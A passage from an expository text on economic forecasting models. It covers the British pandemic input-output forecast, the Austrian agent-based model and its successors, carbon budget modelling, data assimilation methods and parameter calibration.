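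*Forecasting the propagation of pandemic shocks with a dynamic input-output model* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2022) compared a slightly updated version with other official figures. All changes are measured from the last quarter of 2019.

| Quantity | Updated model | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gross output, April | −25.3% | −27.4% |
| Gross output, May | −26.9% | −25.2% |
| Gross output, June | −16.8% | −17.8% |
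| Household spending, second quarter | −21.3% | −25.3% |
| Investment, second quarter | −29.7% | −26.3% |
| Imports, second quarter | −23.9% | −30.6% |
| Wages, second quarter | −4.3% | −1.1% |
| Profits, second quarter | −22.3% | −26.7% |

The May 2020 forecast was much less accurate for single industries than for the total, with an average error of 13.5 percentage points per industry. The total was so accurate partly because errors in different industries cancelled out. The updated version had an average error of 11.8 points. It put car production at 63% of its normal level, but the actual figure was a little above 20%. Car makers had closed voluntarily and lacked foreign parts, whereas the model assumes that imports never run short. The model also overestimated air transport, at about 50% of normal instead of 3%, because the simulated companies kept sending staff on business trips.

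In other cases the model needed the links between industries, as well as the initial shocks, to forecast correctly. Public administration and a group of smaller professional and scientific services both lost very little labour and no household customers. Public administration sells almost entirely to the government and hardly shrank, but the professional services fell to about 75% of normal because other businesses stopped ordering from them. Makers of cement, plaster and similar products recovered in June, both in the model and in reality, because builders, who buy nearly half their output, went back to work.

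### Which assumptions mattered

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021), in *In and out of lockdown*, tried to find out how much of their forecast's success was luck by running all 30 combinations of six estimates of lost labour and five production rules. The results depended more on the labour estimate than on the production rule. One estimate counted only the sectors Britain had closed by law (non-essential shops, hospitality and personal services), which removed just 3% of labour on average. With that estimate, four of the five production rules gave a recession 8 to 12 percentage points too mild.

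The Italian list was stricter than the British rules, but many British firms closed even though the law allowed them to stay open, or couldn't keep their workers far enough apart. The Italian list happened to account for much of this, and Pichler and colleagues say that a correct British list would have made their forecast worse.

The production rule came second. Strict Leontief production wiped out about half of the economy's output when combined with the two most severe estimates of lost labour. With the other four estimates, including the mildest, it overstated the recession by only 4 to 6 percentage points. A rule that is too rigid can therefore partly make up for a shock that is too small, so a good forecast of total output doesn't prove that either assumption was right.

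The original forecast used American data on how much stock each industry holds. When the modellers switched to British data and made a few other small changes, the forecasts for individual industries improved, but the average error in total output grew from 0.6 to 2.5 points. They then gave important inputs half weight, which produced the best combination of errors. They chose this setting after seeing the outcome, so the table above is weaker evidence than the forecast of May 2020.

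Stocks mattered in the simulations, as they do for the pump plant. Halving every industry's stocks raised the losses from shortages to about the size of the direct losses. Hiring speed and households' saving made little difference.

One experiment suggests that the survey ratings can be misleading. In the model, total output falls by half within a month if the repair and installation industry, which is less than half a percent of the economy, loses 80% of its labour. The same loss in a group of personal and recreational services at least six times as large reduces output by only 6%. It is hard to believe that a month without most repairs would halve British output, since factories can postpone much of their maintenance.

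### One event and hardly any agents

The forecast deserves more weight than most results in this field because the researchers published it before anyone knew the outcome. They had no earlier pandemic to fit the parameters to, so they took values from official data and the literature or made educated guesses. That ruled out the kind of tuning the Washington housing team had to guard against.

Still, this success is one number for one quarter. A random guess between 18% and 30%, the range of the two rival forecasts, would land within 0.6 percentage points of the true figure about one time in ten. Six other teams had also published input-output models of the pandemic by early May 2020, mostly for other countries, and with that many models it is less surprising that one came close. Alleman, Schoors and Baetens (2023), in *Validating a dynamic input-output model for the propagation of supply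 and demand*, later checked the same model against data for Belgium, which extends the test to a second country but still covers only the pandemic.

The forecast was also conditional on a lockdown that had already begun, much like Del Negro and co-authors' forecast of the 2008 recession. The model can trace the effects of a shock that users specify in detail for 55 industries, but it can't forecast the next shock.

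Prices in the model never change. The team said at the time that it wasn't forecasting inflation, which stayed low in the first year of the pandemic. But British inflation reached 11% in October 2022, and a model with fixed prices can't represent how shortages contributed to that. Farmer writes that the model's forecasts also matched the following year well, but the published comparisons stop in June 2020 because the assumption that firms can manage without non-critical inputs holds only for a few months.

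Farmer says the model is, in a sense, "not even an agent-based model". One firm represents each industry, one household represents the whole population, and they all follow fixed formulas. The model is closer to Phillips's tanks and pipes, with 55 industries that each hold a stock of every input. Its success is a good argument for tracking flows between industries in detail, but it is hardly evidence that simulating millions of separate people improves a forecast.

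*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) describes a model that combines input-output tables with individual agents. When hotels and restaurants close in the model, food producers and laundries lose orders, laid-off workers spend less, tax revenue falls and the government pays out more in wage support. Bankruptcies then cause further job losses. The modeller doesn't have to program each effect, because they all follow from the tables and the production rule. But the model uses Leontief production, which exaggerated the British recession when it treated every input as essential.

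### The Austrian lockdown scenario

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, applied a simulation with millions of agents to the Austrian lockdowns. They focused on the years after the first collapse, which the British model doesn't cover. In their scenario, recovery from the steep initial fall could take several years. They report that their results were close to those of Austria's main forecasting institutions, but this agreement doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

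Austria's real GDP fell by more than 6% in 2020, was still below its 2019 level in 2021, and passed it in 2022. The scenario's slow recovery over "several years" was therefore roughly right, although the actual recovery was at the fast end of that range.

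## How a whole-economy simulation produces a forecast

Poledna and his co-authors built the Austrian model to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates in ordinary quarters, and the lockdown scenario was a secondary use. Researchers in Canada, Italy and Britain have since adapted the model. It moves forward one quarter at a time, so a forecast for a year ahead is the state of the simulated economy after four quarters, averaged over 500 runs.

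### A simulated copy of Austria

Poledna and colleagues built an agent-based model of Austria in which every person and business has a simulated counterpart. Each step is a quarter, and the simulation starts from the country's accounts for a particular quarter. Most earlier agent-based models of whole economies described invented countries. It was often unclear whether a step stood for a month or a year, and modellers discarded the opening stretch of each run, when the economy was still settling down.

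The version for the end of 2010 has 4.7 million people in the labour market (workers, job-seekers and business owners), 4.1 million outside it (children, pensioners and others), and about 600,000 firms. The model uses 62 of the 64 industries in European statistics, leaving out domestic staff and bodies such as embassies because they produce almost nothing in Austria.

| What the modellers needed | Where they got it |
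|---|---|
| Numbers of people and firms | Census and business statistics |
| What each industry uses to make its product, and what households buy | Input-output tables |
| Tax rates and the share of income that households spend | Government statistics and national accounts |
| Limits on bank lending | Bank regulations and common practice |
| How exports, imports and public spending usually move | Regressions on quarterly data since 1997 |

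The model's nine million people differ in whether they work, which industry they work in, what they earn and what they have saved, but they all pay income tax at the same 21.3% and buy the same basket of goods. The model has only one bank, because the national accounts don't show which firm owes money to which bank. It therefore can't simulate one bank's failure bringing down another.

### Expectations and plans

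Each quarter starts with the agents making a forecast of their own. They use an AR(1) for the country's total output *Y*:

log *Y*ᵉ = α · log *Y*ₜ₋₁ + β + ε

*Y*ᵉ is the output that firms and households expect this quarter, and expected growth γᵉ is the percentage by which it exceeds last quarter's output. A second AR(1) gives expected inflation, πᵉ. The program re-estimates α and β every quarter, adding the simulated quarters to the real record. The term ε is a random shock whose typical size comes from past errors. Every firm and household gets the same shock, so it acts like a nationwide wave of optimism or pessimism.

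Modellers who drop the assumption that people understand the economy must choose among endless ways to misunderstand it, a problem economists call the "wilderness of bounded rationality". Poledna and colleagues choose one simple forecasting formula and estimate its coefficients from data. The formula is wrong because it leaves out the effects of interest rates and exports on growth. But agents who keep re-estimating it eventually get the average and persistence of growth right, and their forecasts aren't consistently too high or too low.

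Firms use the expectation to plan their output:

planned output = last quarter's demand × (1 + γᵉ)

If customers wanted 100 units from a firm last quarter and expected growth is 0.5%, it plans to make 100.5.

The firm also sets its price before it meets any customers:

new price = old price × (1 + rise in costs) × (1 + πᵉ)

Suppose materials account for half of the firm's price and have become 2% more expensive relative to its own product. That adds 1%, and with expected inflation of 0.5%, the firm raises its price by about 1.5%. The formula doesn't include the firm's own sales, so excess demand for its product doesn't lead it to charge more.

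Households plan to spend 93.9% of their expected income on goods and services and 7.4% on housing, slightly more than all of it in total. Leaving aside benefits that everyone receives, an employee who earns 10,000 euros a quarter before tax takes home 6,520 and spends about 6,125 on goods and services. If this person loses the job, they receive 3,586 euros in unemployment benefit and their spending falls to about 3,370. Savings do not affect the budget, whereas households in Godley and Lavoie's model spend 40% of their wealth each period.

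### Loans and jobs

The interest rate comes from a version of the Taylor rule, a formula that describes how central banks respond to inflation and growth:

*r*ₜ = 0.926 · *r*ₜ₋₁ + 0.074 · [−0.34 + 0.5 + 0.32 · (π − 0.5) + 1.30 · γ]

All figures are in per cent per quarter unless marked as annual. The symbols π and γ stand for inflation and growth in the euro area, and 0.5 is the quarterly equivalent of the European Central Bank's 2% annual inflation target. Poledna and colleagues estimated the coefficients from data up to the end of 2010. If euro-area inflation is 0.5% and growth is 0.4%, the expression in square brackets is 0.68, and an interest rate of 0.25% (1% a year) would rise to 0.28% (about 1.13% a year). The simulated country, Austria, produces only about 3% of the euro area's output, so nothing that happens there in the simulation affects the rate.

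Firms that expect to run out of cash ask the bank for a loan. Take a firm with 2 in its account and 100 in debts, which expects a profit of 1. It has to repay 5% of its debt, which is 5, and expects to pay about 0.1 in tax and 0.7 in dividends. It will be 2.8 short, so it asks for 2.8. The bank applies two tests:

- The firm's debts, including the new loan, may not exceed 60% of the value of its buildings and machines. This firm would owe 97.8, so its buildings and machines must be worth at least 163.
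- The bank's own capital must stay above 3% of everything it has lent.

Firms reach the bank in random order, so a sound firm that arrives late may get no loan because weaker ones have used up the bank's capacity to lend.

Hiring works in a similar way. Each employee makes two thirds of a unit in normal hours, so the firm that plans to make 100.5 units needs 151 people. Suppose its demand has jumped and it has only 90. It advertises 61 vacancies. Unemployed people visit firms with vacancies in random order and take the first job they find. Eight join this firm, bringing it to 98, and then nobody is left to hire. A firm with too many people dismisses some at random, and they start looking for work in the same quarter.

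The firm can't attract more staff by raising pay, because hourly wages in the model follow only consumer prices. It can ask for overtime, up to one and a half times normal hours, the most Austrian law allows for short periods. At that maximum, each employee makes one unit.

### Production and the search for sellers

A firm's output is the smallest of four quantities:

output = min(planned output, what the staff can make, what its stock of materials allows, what its machines allow)

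The firm planned to make 100.5 units and had enough materials and machines, but under strict Leontief production its 98 workers limit output to 98 units.

This kind of shortage should be rare in the simulation. Because staff can work overtime, staffing limits a firm's output only when it has less than two thirds of the people it wants. Machines matter more over a long run, because firms buy only enough new ones to replace those they expect to wear out. They never plan to expand, so the model can't produce an investment boom.

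Then customers go shopping. Households, government bodies, foreign buyers and other firms arrive in random order, and each picks a seller in the right industry by lot. The chance of picking firm *i* is

½ · e^(−2*P*ᵢ) / Σ e^(−2*P*ⱼ) + ½ · *Y*ᵢ / Σ *Y*ⱼ

where *P* is price, *Y* is output and the sums run over all firms in the industry. The first half favours cheap firms and the second half favours big ones. Suppose there are only two sellers. The large one makes 90 units and charges 1.00, and the small one makes 10 and charges 0.90. The small firm's chance is half of 55% plus half of 10%, or about 32%. If a seller runs out, the customer tries the others.

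Say that customers want 102 units from the firm that made 98, and it has no old stock. It sells all 98, and the other four units of demand may end in different ways:

- Another firm in the industry, or a foreign supplier, still has goods. The sale goes there, and the country's total spending is unchanged.
- Every seller has run out and the customer is a household. The money stays in the household's account. Next quarter's budget depends only on income, so the household never makes up the missed purchase.
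- Every seller has run out and the customer is a firm. Its stock of materials falls, and it may have to cut production next quarter, because firms can only use materials that they bought earlier.

The firm records that customers wanted 102, and plans to make 102 × 1.005 = 102.5 next quarter. It can't raise its price or its wages in response. A real firm would probably do both, so the Austrian model is likely to understate the inflation that shortages cause.

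If customers had wanted only 95 units, the firm would have put three into storage and offered them again next quarter. Its next plan would have been for 95 × 1.005 = 95.5 units. The formula doesn't subtract the three units in storage, whereas the shop's ordering rule in Forrester's kind of model does subtract stock.

### Closing the books

At the end of the quarter the program updates every account and adds up GDP in the three ways described in the first section. Suppose the firm above has a price of 1, uses 49 of imported materials and replaces them, and pays 30 in wages. Leaving out taxes:

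| Method | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 98 of output − 49 of materials | 49 |
| Income | 30 in wages + 19 in profit | 49 |
| Spending | 98 bought by households − 49 of imports | 49 |

If three units had gone unsold, the spending line would be 95 + 3 − 49, because GDP statistics count unsold goods as bought by the firm that made them. GDP doesn't include the four units that customers wanted but didn't get.

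A programming mistake can easily make the three totals differ. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version of the model, written at the Bank of Italy, that is tested automatically whenever anyone changes the code. One test checks that GDP still equals the sum of all spending after every simulated quarter. Another switches off the random numbers and checks that the results exactly match those of the original program.

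Stock-flow consistency also requires that somebody holds every debt. Each agent in the Austrian model has its own balance sheet, and the central bank's makes the accounts balance. Suppose the government pays out 10 more in pensions than it collects in tax, and pensioners spend 4 of this on imports and leave 6 in the bank. The government's debt rises by 10, and the central bank holds it. Two other debts match that 10: the central bank owes 6 more to the commercial bank, which has 6 more in deposits, and the country owes 4 more to foreigners. Farmer's group had left this step out of its simulation.

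The model's accounts balance, but it treats government borrowing crudely. The government always finds a lender, and its interest rate doesn't rise with its debt, so the model can't produce a debt crisis like the one in Greece.

A firm in the simulation goes bankrupt if its account is overdrawn and its debts exceed everything it owns. Suppose a firm has machines worth 100, loans of 60 and an overdraft of 45. A new firm takes over the machines, along with debts equal to half their value, and the bank writes off the remaining 55. The bank must hold capital equal to at least 3% of its lending, so losing 55 lowers its lending limit by about 1,830. If the bank was already near its limit, other firms will fail to get loans, and some will cut production or go bankrupt too. According to Poledna and colleagues, a bankruptcy can depress the simulated economy for several quarters in this way, though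 the swings that arise inside the model are usually moderate.

### What comes from outside

Five series come from outside the simulated economy: exports, the supply of imports, government consumption, and growth and inflation in the euro area. Each follows its own AR(1) process with random shocks. The shocks to trade and to euro-area growth are linked, so exports tend to fall when euro-area growth does.

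These series matter a great deal because Austria's exports equal about 52% of its GDP and its imports about 48%. A foreign recession appears in the simulation only if the random shocks happen to be bad. Inflation can't come from abroad at all, because the modellers assume that import prices rise at the same rate as Austrian ones. A jump in the world price of gas, for example, would not affect the simulation.

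A user with better information can put it into the simulation. For conditional forecasts, Poledna and colleagues replaced the AR(1) paths of exports, imports and government consumption with the actual figures, which the agents also used to form their expectations. For the lockdown scenario, they took the path of foreign trade from a March 2020 projection by the consultancy Oxford Economics and cut each firm's planned output according to how hard the lockdown hit its industry. A firm with too many staff had a two-thirds chance of putting them on shorter hours instead of dismissing them, and the government topped up those workers' pay to 90% of normal.

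### Why the forecast is an average

Two runs from the same starting quarter give different results, because chance decides who finds a job, which shop a customer visits and how large the shocks are. Poledna and colleagues therefore run the model 500 times, for up to twelve quarters each. If GDP after a year varies by about 2% from run to run, chance makes the average of 500 runs off by only about 2/√500, or 0.09%. They also tried 400 and 600 runs and got almost identical results.

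Averaging many runs removes only the noise from the random numbers. A thousand more runs wouldn't correct errors in the rules or the starting data. The average is also smoother than any single run. If GDP falls by 3% in one run out of ten and grows by 2% in the others, the average is 1.5% growth, a figure that no run produced.

Most of the differences between runs probably come from the five outside series and the two shocks to expectations, which affect the whole country. Chance differences among individual job-seekers and shoppers largely cancel out over nine million people, but those among firms cancel out less because a few firms are very large.

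### How much of this is physics

The Austrian model fits four of the five principles listed in the first section well, the exception being collective behaviour. The program calculates one quantity after another, as a weather model does. Like Bergmann's model, it never solves for a state in which all plans fit together, so goods may go unsold and buyers may be unable to get what they want.

Agents in the simulation trade more like colliding gas molecules than like buyers and sellers in a real economy, though. Each customer picks sellers afresh every quarter, much as a molecule hits whichever other molecule is in its way. Real firms often depend on one supplier for years and are in trouble if it fails, while simulated customers draw another from the same industry.

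Growth in the model comes mainly from the expectations formula, which is ordinary econometrics, and collective behaviour explains rather little of the forecast. The formula's estimated α is close to 1. If it were exactly 1, everybody would expect growth of β each quarter, firms would plan for it, and output would grow at that rate until firms ran short of workers, materials, machines or credit. Poledna and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling growth path, and say that expectations drive growth over the first two to three years.

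The model's GDP forecasts for Austria were about as accurate as those of a plain AR(1), which fits a sceptic's view that simulating nine million people adds little to the AR(1) formula behind the model's expectations. But the agents let the model do things the formula can't do alone, such as forecast unemployment and each industry separately, or show what happens if the government changes a tax or closes the restaurants. For example, the model can show which industries would suffer most from a fall in exports.

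### Who runs these models

At least six versions of the Austrian model exist, and outsiders can inspect only two of them.

| Version | Programming language | Public code |
|---|---|---|
| Poledna and colleagues' original | MATLAB | Yes |
| Version for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku | C++ | No |
| Bank of Canada's CANVAS | MATLAB | No |
| Oxford model, for 38 countries | Python | No |
| Deloitte's commercial version | Java | No |
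| Bank of Italy's BeforeIT.jl | Julia | Yes |

The Bank of Canada went furthest towards using such a simulation in its own work. *CANVAS* (2022), the bank's paper on the Canadian model, presents the model as a contribution to the bank's next generation of models. At that time the bank relied mainly on two older models for its projections, a large DSGE model called ToTEM and a partly statistical model called LENS. Meligrana and colleagues write that the bank has since brought the Canadian model into its analysis of monetary policy. In this version, a firm changes its output and price when its own customers want more than it can supply, which corrects the weakness in the example above. The program also re-estimates the coefficients of the interest-rate rule every quarter.

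The Bank of Italy's computing research unit developed BeforeIT.jl. The bank's documentation, *Behavioural agent-based economic forecasting in Julia* (2024), describes it as a research project that doesn't express the bank's official views. On an ordinary processor, BeforeIT.jl simulates a quarter with eight million agents about 43 times as fast as the original program. Most of the speedup comes from a better method for drawing sellers at random when the odds change after every purchase. A companion package provides starting data for all 27 EU countries for each quarter from 2015 to 2023, so anyone with a laptop can run a forecast for any of these countries.

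The software can also calculate how simulated GDP responds to each of the model's 106,955 parameters and starting values, in about the time it takes to calculate the response to one. Meligrana and colleagues tried this by having the program adjust 17 tax, spending and banking parameters to maximize growth. Simulated GDP rose by about 150% in four quarters. They meant this only as a test of the method, but no real change in taxes or bank rules could more than double a country's output in a year. The model's rules give believable results only near the values that the modellers took from the data.

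Long simulations cause similar problems. Meligrana and colleagues had to change the Canadian version before simulations of around 100 quarters would stabilize. In their long runs, only 25% of firms change their prices each quarter, and agents revise their inflation expectations gradually.

The Seventh Carbon Budget limits the United Kingdom's greenhouse gas emissions from 2038 to 2042. The Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser, expects it to require extra investment of around 1% of GDP. The government set the first six budgets without calculating their effects on growth, inflation or jobs, partly because it had no suitable model. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), by researchers working with the energy department, describes a data-driven agent-based model to fill that gap. The Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford,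 2025) had argued to a parliamentary committee that cutting emissions would change too many parts of the economy at once for models built to study small changes.

*How can we assess the macroeconomic and inequality impacts of Carbon Budgets?* reports the outcome of the project, which Oxford's Agile Initiative ran from July 2025 to June 2026. Preliminary results suggested that the carbon budget could support GDP growth and would have little effect on inflation or unemployment, though the team was still checking the British household data behind these results. The team had also planned to study the effects on rich and poor households, but did less of this once economic growth became a higher priority for the government.

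According to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026), Parliament passed the budget into law on 24 June 2026. The official impact assessment cited the team's policy briefing three times, and the team reported that its talks with officials had strongly informed the economic analysis. Its seminars each drew more than 100 government analysts, and one for the whole civil service drew about 500.

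The project had some influence on policy before anyone had tested the model for this purpose. Poledna and colleagues tested the Austrian model's forecasts only up to three years ahead, while the carbon budget starts twelve years after the law passed. The British team can defend using the model to compare policies, since an error that affects the runs with and without the budget equally will cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. But an error in how firms replace gas boilers or petrol cars would affect only the run with the budget. The team is now looking for money for another year of validation.

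## Choosing the starting state and the parameters

Every whole-economy simulation needs a starting state and a set of parameters before it can run. The starting state lists what each simulated person, firm and bank has in the first quarter, such as a job, savings, debts or stocks of materials. The parameters determine how they behave afterwards, such as what share of their income households spend. Weather forecasters need the same two things, and builders of economic simulations often look to them for methods. The comparison works fairly well for the starting state but much less well for the parameters, because economists have little data and no agreed laws of motion to take them from.

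### Measuring the present

Weather forecasters measure the atmosphere, run a simulation many times from slightly different starting points, and correct it every few hours as new measurements arrive. Economic modellers have copied the first two steps, but they hardly ever correct their simulations as new data arrive.

The Austrian model starts with exactly the GDP and industry sizes of the chosen quarter, as Meligrana and colleagues note. But no statistical office publishes every person's income, savings and job, so modellers build an artificial population that matches the published totals. One standard method, iterative proportional fitting, rescales a survey again and again. Take a survey of 100 households:

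| | Poor | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 40 | 10 |
| Old | 20 | 30 |

Suppose the census shows that 60% of households are young and 50% are poor. Multiplying the top row (young) by 60/50 and the bottom row (old) by 40/50 gives the right ages but makes 64% of households poor. Multiplying the poor column by 50/64 and the other column by 50/36 corrects that but leaves only 54% young. After a few more rounds both totals are right, and the young are still much more likely to be poor, as in the survey.

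Surveys and national accounts often use different definitions, too. The accounts include the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves in consumption, but an American survey that Pangallo used for a simulation of New York didn't cover it. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona write that modellers often need more code to set up the starting state than for the model itself. Where a country lacks data, they suggest using data from a similar one. In their experience, this changes some agents' figures by a few percentage points and barely affects the totals.

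A good starting state helps most over short horizons. Farmer says the 2020 lockdown forecast depended mostly on the input-output tables and stocks, and little on the free parameters. Bouchaud calls this approach "educated extrapolation" and expects parameters to matter more as the horizon grows.

Some important quantities don't appear in any accounts. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that a modeller could only get the timing of the 2008 recession right by estimating hidden imbalances in the financial system as they built up. Weather forecasters infer hidden quantities from visible ones when they correct their simulations.

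### Correcting the simulation as data arrive

Meteorologists call this correction data assimilation, and it has greatly improved their forecasts. The simplest method, the Kalman filter, takes a weighted average of the forecast and the measurement:

corrected value = forecast + *K* · (measurement − forecast)

*K* = forecast variance / (forecast variance + measurement variance)

The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose a simulation forecasts 5.0% unemployment with a typical error of 0.6 points, and a survey with a typical error of 0.3 points finds 6.0%. The survey's weight, *K*, is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8, so the corrected figure is 5.8%. Its typical error is about 0.27 points, smaller than either source's.

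The ensemble Kalman filter extends this to quantities that nobody measured. It uses many runs of the simulation to find out which quantities move together. Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2025), in *Agent-based models of the United States wealth distribution with Ensemble Kalman Filter*, give an example with three people and three runs:

| Wealth | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person | 150 | 170 | 130 |
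| Poor person A | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Poor person B | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The data then give an average wealth of 150 for the rich and 11 for the poor. Run 1 matches the average for the rich, but its average for the poor is only 7.5. If both measurements have a typical error of 5%, the filter raises A's wealth in run 1 from 10 to about 15. (This leaves out the small random errors that the method adds to each run's copy of the data.) B stays at 5, because B's wealth was the same in every run. The rich person's wealth rises from 150 to about 170, further from the measured value, because in these runs the rich person was richer whenever A was. Three runs are far too few to tell a real link from a coincidence, so a practical application needs many more.

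Particle filters copy the runs that match the new data and drop the rest, without adjusting any of them. This works for any kind of model, but it can take an enormous number of runs. If a run has an even chance of getting each industry about right, about one run in 1,000 will match ten industries, and one in 260,000 will match eighteen. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) describes a simulation of pedestrians in which the number of runs needed grew exponentially with the number of agents. In a similar crowd simulation, the filter dropped runs that would have predicted the crowd well later on.

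Economists have tried both methods on small models. Lux applied a particle filter to models of financial markets in *Estimation of agent-based models using sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2018), estimating the parameters and the hidden variables together. Oswald and colleagues applied the ensemble Kalman filter to two models of American wealth from 1990 to 2022, each with only 100 agents. They corrected the simulations using monthly estimates of the wealth of four groups, from the top 1% to the bottom half, and the corrected simulations fitted the data better than the uncorrected ones. Some improvement was to be expected, because the filter pulls the simulation towards the same series that they used to measure its error, so the result doesn't show that the corrected models forecast better.

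In one of their models the filter could push poor agents' wealth below zero, after which it fell without limit, so they added a step to prevent this. Jobs are harder to handle because, as *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation* (2021) points out, the ensemble Kalman filter works only on continuous quantities, and a worker can't be 80% employed. *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (2026) gets round this problem for epidemics by using the filter to correct the regional totals, then changing individual agents' disease states until they add up to the corrected totals.

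To raise unemployment from 5.0% to 5.8%, an economic version of the program would have to choose which workers lose their jobs, then change their incomes, their employers' wage bills and the government's spending on benefits. Otherwise the accounts would no longer balance.

Economic data are also much poorer than weather data. A weather service can check today's forecast tomorrow, and do so thousands of times a year, whereas GDP figures come out four times a year and statisticians keep revising them. A filter can allow for errors in the data, but only if somebody knows how large they are.

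Builders of the large models therefore create a new starting state from each quarter's accounts and discard the old simulation. Anything the accounts don't show, such as which firms are close to bankruptcy, doesn't carry over between forecasts. Oswald and colleagues suggest that data assimilation could help the Austrian model forecast more reliably and further ahead, but wanted to test it on simple models first.

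### Too few quarters

Parameters have a different problem, which is a shortage of data. Farmer puts the number of free parameters in a model like Smets and Wouters's at 40 or more, and modellers have to estimate them from the roughly 300 quarters since the Second World War. Those quarters contain little information, since Wiese compressed the standard series to about 500 bytes. If he used Smets and Wouters's seven series, or 2,100 figures, each figure would add less than two bits on average, roughly enough to record whether it was well below, a little below, a little above or well above what the earlier figures implied.

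Much of that information describes one-off events, which reveal little about how firms normally set prices. Waiting for more data doesn't help much. Errors in estimated parameters typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so halving them would take another 900 quarters, or 225 years.

Data on individual households and firms make it easier to estimate some parameters, such as how much people cut their spending when they lose their jobs. In the national series, unemployment, interest rates and prices all move at once, so their effects are hard to separate. A survey of 10,000 households in one year may include hundreds who lost a job and thousands who didn't, all facing the same interest rates.

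Farmer would like to simulate every real household and firm. This would require records of who supplies whom, which exist only in countries where value-added tax returns name both parties to a sale. Modellers would also have to protect people's privacy. Even then, data from one calm year can't show how the same households would behave in a slump.

### The objection of endless rules

Better data can't settle which rules the agents should follow, a problem that Christopher Sims called the "wilderness of bounded rationality" in 1980. It matters for forecasting because a modeller who is free to change the rules can reproduce almost any past, so a good fit to past data is no evidence that the model will forecast well.

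One reply is to leave the modeller as few choices as possible. Poledna and colleagues took the Austrian model's parameters from accounts or estimated them from time series, without searching for values that made the whole model fit. They still had to choose the rules in which those parameters appear.

Laboratory experiments can help with that choice, since economists can watch how people forecast or set prices. Farmer also suggests slowing a simulation down to human speed, letting real people make some of the agents' decisions, and writing rules that imitate them. He says hardly anyone has tried this.

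Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona add that DSGE modellers make arbitrary choices too, for example in the formula for how people value leisure against consumption. They recommend replacing a rule with recorded data wherever the model isn't meant to study that rule. The New York pandemic model took people's movements from mobile phone data and used a single parameter for how much fear of infection reduced their contacts. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona want modellers to test whether each remaining rule improves out-of-sample forecasts, and to drop any that doesn't.

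### Stiff and sloppy parameters

The objection is also weaker if most of the choices hardly affect the results. Suppose a model's output is proportional to the product of two parameters. Raising both by 10% raises output by 21%, but raising one by 10% and lowering the other by 9% barely changes it. Physicists and biologists call the first combination stiff and the second sloppy. No amount of output data can determine each parameter separately, but a forecaster needs only their product.

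Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*, looked for such combinations in Mark-0, the simple model with tipping points, and in several DSGE models. They changed each parameter slightly, recorded how the output changed, and collected the results in a matrix *H*. A small change δ in the logarithms of the parameters changes the output by about

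½ · δᵀ*H*δ

Each eigenvector of *H* is an independent combination of parameters, and its eigenvalue λ measures how strongly that combination affects the output. To change the output by the same amount along each eigenvector, a modeller has to move the parameters a distance proportional to 1/√λ.

This version of Mark-0 has 14 parameters, and two combinations of them had much larger eigenvalues than the rest. The other eigenvalues were around 100,000 times smaller than the largest, so a modeller has to move about 300 times as far along the sloppiest combination as along the stiffest to change the output by the same amount. Estimating the sloppiest combination as precisely as the stiffest would take about 100,000 times as much data.

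The stiff combinations in Mark-0 pointed towards the nearest tipping point. Gualdi and colleagues had missed one important parameter, the share of their money that households spend, when they mapped the model by hand. In the DSGE models, the stiffest combinations consisted mostly of parameters for the outside shocks, and the parameters describing households and firms made little difference. This fits McDonald and Shalizi's finding that the Smets–Wouters model forecast nearly as well with some badly wrong parameters.

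Sloppiness is a good answer to the worry about too many parameters, but only a partial answer to the one about too many rules. All 14 parameters belong to one set of rules, and a different set might have different stiff combinations. A parameter that barely affects unemployment can still matter for another question, such as the effect of a wage subsidy. Changes in the stiff combinations move the simulated economy towards tipping points, so a small error in one of them could put it in the wrong regime.

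*Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules for expectations more directly, using a version of a larger model that combines swings in demand with innovation by competing firms. In this version, firms switch between five ways of forecasting demand, such as assuming that it will stay the same or that a trend will continue.

Blando and colleagues varied twelve parameters one at a time and recorded unemployment, growth and one firm's market share over 600 steps. They kept adding runs of each setting until the averages were precise enough, which took between about 1,450 and 14,000 runs. Modellers often use only 50 or 100. The parameters for credit, policy and the structure of the economy had the strongest effects, while several in the forecasting rules had much weaker ones.

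This is reassuring, because critics object most to the rules for expectations. But Naumann-Woleske and colleagues warn that changing one parameter at a time can miss important combinations. The result also may not apply to models such as the Austrian one, whose growth comes mainly from expectations.

### Calibrating the Oxford model with a neural network

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024), from the Oxford team, uses a neural network to choose the parameters of a model with many rules. The model starts from the Austrian design and simulates each of the 38 OECD countries in turn, trading with a single "rest of the world". Each agent represents 1,000 real ones, and there are 18 industries. People live in households that differ in age, income and wealth. They buy, sell and rent homes in a market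 based on the Washington housing model, and several banks offer them mortgages and other loans.

Some of the model's parameters don't appear in any data, such as how much a staff shortage discourages a firm from planning to produce more. The usual statistical method would calculate how probable the real data are for each possible value, but nobody can write down a formula for that probability in a simulation with so many random meetings. It is also hard to improve the values by small steps. Firms hire whole workers, so a tiny change in a parameter usually does nothing and occasionally makes the output jump. Meligrana and colleagues found that measuring the output's sensitivity to a parameter this way could be reliable over one simulated quarter but not over four.

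Neural posterior estimation avoids both problems, because it only requires running the simulation many times:

1. Choose a range of plausible values for each parameter. Wiese and colleagues treated every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
2. Draw a set of values at random, run the simulation and summarise its output. They used the average growth rates of five series: GDP, prices, household consumption, government consumption and investment.
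3. Repeat this for a million draws, to get a million pairs of parameters and outputs.
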